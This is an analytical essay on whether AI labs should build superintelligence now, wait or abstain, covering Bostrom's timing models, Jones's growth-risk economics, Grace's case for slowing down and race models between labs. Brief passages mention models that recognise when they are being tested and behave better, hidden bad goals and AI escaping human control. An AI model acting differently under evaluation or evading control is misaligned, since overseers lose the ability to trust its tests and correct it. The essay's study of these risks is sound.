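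Finally, the essays leave much less room for delay. Bostrom's 2003 paper, according to its abstract, considered whether the development of superintelligent machines should be "accelerated or retarded", so it treated slowing down as a possibility. His companion argument implied that even a small gain in safety would justify a delay of millions of years. Altman mentions no delay in his three essays, except for any time needed to solve alignment. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build AI nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

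He did see room for a "slight moderation". Denying chips to authoritarian states might hold them back by a few years, and democracies could then use part of that lead to build more carefully.

Bostrom was calculating how valuable a delay would be, and Amodei was judging how much delay anyone could get, so they need not disagree about how much safety is worth. If Amodei accepted Bostrom's calculation as well as his own judgement, he would think a long delay highly desirable but impossible, and he should then support nearly anything that made it more feasible. In January 2026 he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, and did not say how long a delay he would want if he could have one. By September he was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

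### Does danger sell?

Amodei's worry about seeming to promote his own company anticipated the most common complaint about these essays, that their warnings and promises are both advertisements. A company that says its product might end civilization is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. If AI is coming anyway, an investor may conclude that somebody will make a fortune from it and that it might as well be the responsible company. Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

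The timing of some essays is at best suggestive evidence for the charge. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wrote that arguably the most interesting question about *The Intelligence Age* was why Altman published it when he did. He wondered whether it was meant to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion, but also whether Altman was reflecting on the launch of a new model or simply had some spare time. The contents of the essays are better evidence. Altman argued in one essay that the world must produce far more computing power and in the next that investment should keep growing exponentially, and OpenAI needed both.

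Hype can also grow beyond what its creators intend. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. He was also promoting the company's new models, and some fans took employees' hints about them to mean that OpenAI had already built AGI. Later that month he told those fans to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Amodei's warnings haven't obviously hurt business either. He mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spent publicly disagreeing with the American government about AI policy. He offers this as proof that a company can speak its mind without suffering for it, and a critic could cite the same figure as evidence that doing so helped sales. The figure alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because Anthropic's products also improved a great deal that year. Axios reported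 that they were much discussed in Silicon Valley when the essay appeared.

Others defended the essays. A columnist in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* rejected the cynical view that the essay was only a pitch for more money, and quoted Amodei's statement that people need hope as well as fear. That statement doesn't settle much, because a good pitch would include it too. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* more sensibly described Altman's June essay as a serious piece meant both to inform and to persuade.

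The strongest evidence that the fear is sincere is that Legg and Altman expressed it before they had companies to promote. Legg wrote about a nightmare scenario in 2008, before DeepMind existed, and Altman published his warnings about extinction months before OpenAI was founded. Amodei has also asked for things that a salesman would normally avoid, such as extra taxes on AI companies, close public scrutiny of them, and laws requiring them to publish information about their models' risks. Taxes and scrutiny would burden Anthropic, but some of his other requests would affect it less than they seem to, because it already publishes most of what the transparency laws require and the export controls he supports hold back its Chinese competitors.

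The other companies' behavior is also a problem for critics who say that warnings of danger are advertising. Altman wrote less about catastrophe as OpenAI grew and needed more capital, and Zuckerberg hardly wrote about it at all while his company was spending enormous sums to catch up. If warnings of extinction helped raise money, they should have become more common. The charge of advertising therefore fits Altman's promises better than it fits Amodei's warnings.

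Warnings might still help Anthropic in particular, because it markets itself as the careful lab. Some customers, recruits and investors presumably choose it for that reason, so a vivid account of the danger makes its brand more valuable. Amodei could benefit from this even if he believes everything he writes.

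## When does the argument favour building over waiting or abstaining?

A founder can sincerely believe that superintelligence might end disease or end humanity and still be wrong to build it now. Whether building now is right depends on the alternatives. People could give the technology up for ever, but they could also build it later, when they know more about making it safe.

Suppose that today's world is worth 1, a world in which superintelligence goes well is worth 10, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is worth 0. If building now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for never building. But if safety research could cut the risk to 5 per cent, waiting for that research and then building would be worth 9.5.

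Building can be far better than abstaining for ever and still be worse than waiting. With these numbers, building is better than abstaining at any risk below 90 per cent, so showing that superintelligence is worth a 10 per cent risk does little to settle whether to start this year.

The result changes if only people alive now count. Suppose the wait takes 20 years and 15 per cent of them die before it ends. Those people get only the value of today's world, which is 1, and the other 85 per cent get 9.5 on average, so waiting is worth about 8.2. Building now is still worth 9.0, so it is the better choice.

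| Choice (invented numbers) | Value if the date doesn't matter | Value for people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Build now at 10% risk | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Wait 20 years, then build at 5% risk | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For people alive now, building immediately would be worth 9.0 in this example. A 20-year wait would be worth only about 8.7, even if it removed the risk completely. A five-year wait, in which about 4 per cent of these people would die, would be worth 9.2. If building now carried a 30 per cent risk, it would be worth 7.0, and even the 20-year wait would be better. Whether to wait therefore depends on how long the wait is, how much safer it makes building, and how dangerous it is to build today. The example also assumes that nobody else builds in the meantime, which is a separate question.

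### What a delay costs

A delay of 20 years is almost no loss to anyone who counts future people. Bostrom argued in 2003 that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. The future could last billions of years, and one per cent of a billion is ten million, so losing ten million years for certain is about as bad as a one per cent chance of losing the whole future. In the example, waiting cuts the risk by five points, so by the same calculation it would be worthwhile even if it took fifty million years.

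But waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. In the example, waiting would lose its advantage if the chance of some other existential catastrophe during the 20 years were more than about 5 per cent. McAleese (2022) concluded in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low. He added that delay could itself make AI more dangerous, for instance if cheap computing power accumulated and made later progress very sudden.

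*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies the same trade-off to timing. In the model, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving equals the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might just encourage them to deploy sooner. This possibility is a problem for Anthropic, which hopes that rivals will copy its methods.

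In 2003, Bostrom made an exception for the person-affecting view, on which he thought the answer depended on whether anyone then alive would live to enjoy the benefits. If nobody would, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people, a terrible loss but comparable to other human tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some might, they had to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and he didn't calculate the balance.

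### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected to the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. He preferred the comparison with a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die every day. He also responded to the title of a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by noting that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

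His first model has only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumed that an average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

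This makes the same comparison with abstaining as the invented example, but in years of life instead of points, and it doesn't show when to launch either. His second model adds the option of waiting. People keep dying at the present rate, about 2.5 per cent a year, while safety work cuts the risk from AI by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year would cut it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is short.

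| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

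It makes sense to wait longest when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow rate. Fast safety work needs only a short wait, and waiting is pointless if the work achieves nothing. In the invented example, the risk halves in 20 years, a fall of about 3.4 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model, that is too slow to justify any delay when the risk starts at 10 per cent.

In the top row of the table, there is no prospect of safety progress. There, launching at once is the best choice in the model even when the chance of killing everyone is 80 per cent, because a one-in-five chance of 1,400 years is worth 280 years on average. Bostrom knew that few people think like this about their own lives, so he added three adjustments. The first is that people care 3 per cent less about each successive year. That makes 1,400 years worth less than twice as much as 40, and the highest risk worth taking,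 when the only alternative is never launching, drops to about 44 per cent. He also allowed for extra years to matter less the more of them a person already has, and for life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now. With all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best policy in the model is to wait 8.4 years and then launch, even though the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 per cent. On the model's assumptions, waiting another year would lose more than it gained.

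The last part of the paper divides the wait into two phases, before and after someone has a system capable of superintelligence. In the first phase, researchers can work only on weaker predecessors. In the second they can study the system itself, and Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall". He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. On these assumptions the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

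Legg made a similar point in 2011, when he said that people can't make something safe before they know what it is. Bostrom has now put numbers on it, but he chose them himself, and the advice to hurry in the first stage depends heavily on them. If the real system were as hard to understand as its predecessors, hurrying would have achieved little. The plan also assumes that the danger begins at deployment. If a system could do serious harm while researchers were still testing it, they would have much less time to learn from it how to make it safe. Whoever built the system would also have to delay releasing an extremely valuable product that was ready to deploy.

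Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he listed more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, from driving the work into secret military programmes to becoming a permanent ban. He also seems to have hesitated over his main conclusion, that people alive now would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. This "becomes clear" in the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, but only "becomes plausible" in the copy he posted for discussion on the forum LessWrong.

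### Whose lives, and whose decision?

The replies on the forum were mostly about the moral assumption, since the arithmetic is hard to fault. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the paper combines a person-affecting view with a very thin account of what is good for people. Besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and the model gives no weight to the last of these.

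Another commenter asked what earlier generations should have done on the same reasoning. A generation that saw some chance of immortality would have had to gamble humanity's survival on it, and if it had lost, nobody alive today would exist. In its simplest form, the model favours the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3 per cent, and earlier generations had nothing close to that. But if people in 1500 had had a 5 per cent chance, the simple model would have favoured taking it, without weighing the loss of everyone born since.

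Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. Others defended the view as closer to how most people behave. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not find it uniquely bad. Still, anyone who gives even modest weight to future people will usually end up much closer to Bostrom's 2003 position, because there could be so many of them.

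Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was angrier. He is a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him on AI. He accused Bostrom of building himself an escape route, since Bostrom could always say that he was only following the person-affecting view to see where it led. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he puts off. (Bostrom had put off the analysis that includes future generations, and admitted that he might never do it.)

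Häggström's best point is about consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would think the question mad. He asks for the support of a solid majority rather than everyone on earth, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom wrote on the forum that a patient usually makes the final decision, but that an analyst can still help by setting out the trade-offs. Yet by Bostrom's own account, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable, so any date would force a large risk on people who had good reason to refuse it.

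An average over everybody also hides how unevenly the benefits might be shared. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, though almost nobody would call that a good result.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

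Bostrom's model is about length of life, but much of what the labs promise is abundance. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in order to get rich faster. In his basic model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent a year that Americans have enjoyed for a century and a half. Each year of use also carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, though Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up". For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the only decision is how many years' worth of AI to use.

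Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives put at risk. Jones estimates that in the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In his example, AI offers ten percentage points of growth for each percentage point of risk, so people should keep using it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

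How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of about one in three. Next he raises the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 (the logarithmic case) to 2, which means that the value of extra money falls faster. Well-being now has an upper limit, however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all in either case.

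With risk aversion of 2, the ceiling means the good outcome could not be worth ten times as much as today's world, as it was in the invented example. Jones's numbers put today's well-being at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even infinite wealth would be worth only about 1.17 times today's world, and the largest acceptable risk in exchange for it would be one in seven. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same dividing line in a different model. When the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk however much AI speeds up growth, and when it is 1 or lower, society should tolerate much more.

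Longer lives change the result because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the danger. A rich person gains little from another million dollars but a lot from another fifty years. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's SIEPR, where he is a senior fellow, Jones said he was surprised to find that halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. So the case for taking large risks depends far more on Amodei's promise of 150-year lives than on Altman's promise of abundance. If most of the medical gains could come from narrower systems, as Suleyman hopes, very little would justify the risk of building superintelligence.

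Jones also noted that the people designing AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to take these gambles. He doesn't regard his results as predictions or as advice.

In his basic model, a society can use the technology or stop using it, and the technology never becomes safer, so the model doesn't measure the value of waiting. Houlden (2024) explored what happens if a pause allows safety to improve, in the blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had been picking the best of the nearby options and missing better ones further away. With the error fixed, a pause was the best choice in some cases, which shows how easily this kind of calculation can miss the case for waiting.

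### Very unlikely or nearly certain

Most of these calculations matter only if the risk is neither very low nor very high, and some writers think it is clearly one or the other. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Agar argued that it was low. He accepted that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence and that people could probably not stop one that had decided to kill them, but he denied that AI research was likely to produce such a superintelligence.

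His main argument is that people should sometimes expect to solve a problem they have not yet solved. In 2016 nobody could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from. He contrasted this with fetching a live tyrannosaur from the past, which nobody has any idea how to do, and he thought controlling AI was more like the battery problem. Machines that act in the world would be clumsy at first, so their makers would notice bad behaviour and correct it while it was still harmless, as parents do with small children. Many such machines, improving gradually, would also keep one another in check. Progress in AI would supply the solution, so delaying AI would only delay the solution.

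Agar compared the danger to that of going for a jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is still worthwhile for a healthy person. In the invented example, if the risk were one in a thousand, building now would be worth 9.99, and waiting could add at most 0.01.

He was right that AI would improve by steps and that many flaws would show up early. But he imagined programmers fixing those flaws by rewriting "any offending lines of code", and today's models are trained on data, so there is no such line to rewrite. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model can sometimes tell when researchers are testing it, so good behaviour in a clumsy system may be weak evidence of how a capable one will behave. His main example of a benefit is software that looks for patterns in cancer data, and he says himself that many of the gains come from this kind of AI and not from attempts to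 build conscious robots. Those gains are a good reason to build such software, but a much weaker reason to accept any risk from a superintelligence.

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom reports that they want a global ban, without a time limit, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If they are right and the risk is, say, 99 per cent, building is worth 0.1 in the example, a tenth of what people have already. The good outcome would have to be worth more than a hundred times today's world for building to be the better choice, and no benefit would be large enough if the catastrophe were certain.

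Their view, though, supports waiting a very long time rather than abstaining for ever. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity do it safely. In 2008 Yudkowsky had not expected smarter humans to arrive in time to help, but a ban that held would allow time for that. Bostrom's basic model also gives long waits if the risk is as high as they think. If it starts at 99 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 16 years, and if it falls by a hundredth each year, about 35. So even someone who accepts their estimate of the danger today still has to ask how fast safety research can reduce it, and how other methods would change the answer.

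### Can care lower the risk?

Amodei's objection that the odds are not fixed applies to sums like these. He argues that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers add and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks that well-made AI will be among the best defences against carelessly made AI.

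This is a good criticism of anyone who asks only whether a 10 per cent risk is worth taking. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's timing models, in which safety work reduces the risk every year, and it doesn't settle whether to wait. If Anthropic's care could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 without slowing anything down, building now would be worth 9.5 in the example, and the case for delay would mostly disappear. If the care took twenty years, it would amount to waiting. Most of the measures Amodei lists, such as careful training, looking inside models and holding them back, take at least some time.

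We also can't assume that care works. It means almost nothing that nobody has lost control of a superintelligence, because nobody has built one. Better evidence would come from developers who predicted how their next, more capable model would misbehave, applied their safety methods, and found much less misbehaviour than in a similar model trained without them. They would need tests that the model couldn't recognise as tests. Researchers could also hide a bad goal in a model and see whether a separate team could find it without knowing what to look for. If these methods kept working as models grew more capable, Amodei's claim would be much easier to believe. If they worked on small models but failed on large ones, that would be a strong reason to wait.

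Even honest tests may not be precise enough to settle whether to build now or wait. In one of his later models, Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Such tests quickly expose a system that is almost certain to be disastrous. But a system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 5 per cent risk passes 95 per cent of the time, so a company would need more than fifty passes in a row before the results favoured the lower risk by twenty to one. In the invented example, the choice between building now and waiting depended on which of those two risks was correct.

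Testing still improved the outcome in every scenario Bostrom tried, sometimes by showing that it was safe to launch sooner. He added the condition that the people in charge must be willing and able to let the results change their decision. A company that wanted outsiders to rely on a promise to stop, like Amodei's, could say in advance which test results would make it wait, and for how long.

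## Would AGI be built anyway, and does a careful entrant make the race safer?

In Bostrom's models of delay, a single decision-maker picks the date. Companies have rivals, though, and the reason they usually give for not waiting is that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

"Anyway" can mean that somebody will build AGI eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that it would make no difference if one particular lab stayed out. You could be certain that AGI will exist by 2100 and still think that one more lab would bring it forward by five years or make everyone in the field more careless. A founder who fears the technology needs the third claim, or something close to it, to justify building it, but founders have argued for that claim least. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, for example, didn't argue for it.

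The claim that AGI would be built eventually is the easiest to accept, since it requires only Bostrom's conjecture about what humanity invents in the very long run. But Bostrom doesn't seem to have thought that holding research back is futile. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that *Superintelligence* describes scientists arguing that it is futile whenever someone proposes to cut their funding, and she reads Bostrom as rejecting that argument.

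The claim that AGI will be built soon rests mostly on the record of scaling. That record helps predict what will happen if companies keep multiplying their spending, but not whether anyone could make them stop.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote her essay because the people most worried about extinction had, in her experience, hardly discussed slowing AI down. In her caricature, they propose to build a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years, and give up. When someone then suggests stopping other people from building the dangerous kind, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She is right to object to this double standard. Yudkowsky had preferred plans that need only one determined group, but such a plan is no easier if nobody in the group knows how to carry it out.

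Grace's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

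Human germline editing, which makes inheritable genetic changes, is the closest thing on her list to a clear success. Countries have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The norm survived even though one scientist with a modest laboratory could break it. But the incentive to break it was weak, because an edited child takes twenty years to grow up, whereas a better AI model can earn money in the month a company releases it.

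The ban on biological weapons is a more worrying success. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Most states seem to have complied, perhaps because, as Grace concedes, the weapons aren't very useful. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. A superintelligence that nobody could control would have the same defect, but an AI slightly better than the enemy's would not, and it is hard to know in advance at what point a more capable AI would become uncontrollable.

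Nuclear weapons are the obvious case where this argument failed, and Altman made the comparison himself when he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Physicists urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, but Germany never came close. When that became clear in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat left the project on grounds of conscience, but nearly everyone else stayed and the work continued.

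So people don't develop every valuable technology as fast as they can. AI is still harder to restrain than anything on Grace's list, because companies can sell every model they build on the way to AGI, whereas a half-built bomb is worthless.

### How hard would AI be to stop?

In one respect, AI is easier to restrain than gene editing. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, buildings that are hard to hide, and many specialized chips, most of which come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer. Only a few companies and governments could do it, so there are not many people to persuade. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

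The computing done inside the buildings is much harder to see. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector would have to check what they were computing as well as count them. Methods also improve, which makes any given capability cheaper to reach. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. If he is right, the leading labs could gain only a short delay by stopping on their own, and a longer one would require control over chips and research everywhere.

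Yudkowsky thinks such a delay postpones the problem. Grace thinks a year or two is worth a lot, because safety research continues in that time and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. She also observes that regulation and public distaste often cause delays of much more than two years. Her view fits better with Bostrom's timing models, in which waiting months or a few years is often the best choice.

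She finds some arguments against slowing down now plausible. Fast progress today might make later progress smoother, and labs might do better to save whatever slowing they can manage until the systems are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them. She considers these arguments unsettled and says she could go either way on particular measures. Her essay makes a much stronger case that people dismissed slowing down too early than that it would work.

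### If they build, should we?

Grace also asked whether a rival's project is a reason to start one's own. In her version of an arms race, building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. She then changed the game so that building might destroy everybody, in which case each player loses 10 units.

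| You and your rival | No risk of doom | 50% risk of doom | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the middle column, a player does best by copying the rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 0 and building yields −1. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. With these payoffs, a player should always build when the risk is below 45 per cent, never build when it is above 90 per cent, and copy the rival when it is in between.

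Amodei's 2023 estimate of the chance of things going wrong was well below 45 per cent, so on Grace's numbers he should race. But she says the numbers are made up, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of a research project. If the loss from extinction is set at 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8. Amodei's estimate was at least 10 per cent, so he should then do whatever his rivals do. His choice would depend on whether they will build it anyway, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling, since each side builds only because it expects the other to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a more recent essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the same assumption and includes sliders for readers to enter their own estimates.

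Even when the rival is certain to race, joining in may not be best. In another of Grace's models, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. She sets the risk of doom from an unaligned AGI at only 7 per cent, with another 7 per cent chance that it locks in a mediocre future, and assumes that the rival spends nothing on safety and has slightly worse values. Although these assumptions seem to favour racing, the best policy in the model is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the chance of beating it. This result depends on the rival using the work, and Anthropic would reply that a company has to be at the frontier before rivals will copy it. But a founder needs to compare building a lab with the best thing the same people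 could do outside one, not just with doing nothing.

### A proposal to abstain together

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the same date as Bloomberg Law's article *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories.

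Everybody would abstain at once under the prohibition, so a lab that complied would not be leaving the field to somebody worse. That answers the companies' main objection to stopping, at least in theory. The prohibition would also end once two conditions were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is generous, since nobody knows how long meeting the conditions would take.

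The short text doesn't settle who would judge the consensus or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than Bostrom's. Nobody can be sure before training a model whether it will meet that threshold, so a workable law would probably have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as computing power. Such a limit would also restrict some systems that are not superintelligent.

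A poll the institute published with the statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5 per cent figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who don't support the status quo may want something else or have no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, though it comes from a campaigning organization's own poll.

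In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reports that Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. He also reports that in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with a similar aim. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that lobbies for such laws, so he had reason to make the momentum sound strong. Neither the bill nor the announcement is close to a treaty that binds the United States and China, but they show that legislators had become willing to propose joint abstention, which they were not when Altman concluded that nobody could stop AI.

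### What new labs did to the pace

Any claim about how OpenAI affected the speed of the field is partly inference, because nobody can observe the 2010s without it. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders meant to move fast enough to overtake DeepMind. There is much less evidence that DeepMind hurried in response during OpenAI's first years. DeepMind was also never quite alone, since Google had a second AI group and Facebook had its own. OpenAI probably did more to speed up the field by showing what worked. Its scaling laws and GPT-3 gave other companies a reason to spend more on larger models.

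The evidence about ChatGPT is better. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a paper that uses game theory to study AI developers, users and regulators, credits ChatGPT's commercial success with sparking interest in more capable models among the world's leading technology companies. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of its release, according to *The New York Times*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two AI groups in April. It had already built capable chatbots without releasing them, so the quickest change was in its willingness to release them. The change may also have brought AGI closer. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because products bring in the money that pays for larger models.

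Anthropic's effect is the hardest to judge. Its founders left OpenAI, so at first they moved talent from one lab to another, which may have slowed OpenAI a little. They also held back the first Claude. But once Anthropic was selling models, every other lab had one more strong competitor. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter from 2026, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, the best-known advocate of accelerating AI. People with opposite views on whether AI should go faster can share a dislike of Anthropic, but their letter is not evidence that Anthropic has sped up AI development.

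*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to think that a split like this one can do harm even if it brings in no new money. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread across more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of doom goes up. Applied to Anthropic, this suggests that dividing OpenAI's researchers between two companies would by itself have made the race more dangerous, unless the new company was different enough to make up for it.

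### How a lead buys safety

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

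Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that can see each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d*. It will hold back as long as

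*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is also the result in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would prefer to do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it, while a win by the leader would be worth only 0.25. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

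Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, meaning how much each minds losing, but the leader cuts corners because of the runner-up's enmity. A lab founded out of fear of DeepMind, as OpenAI partly was, is the kind of runner-up that forces a leader to hurry.

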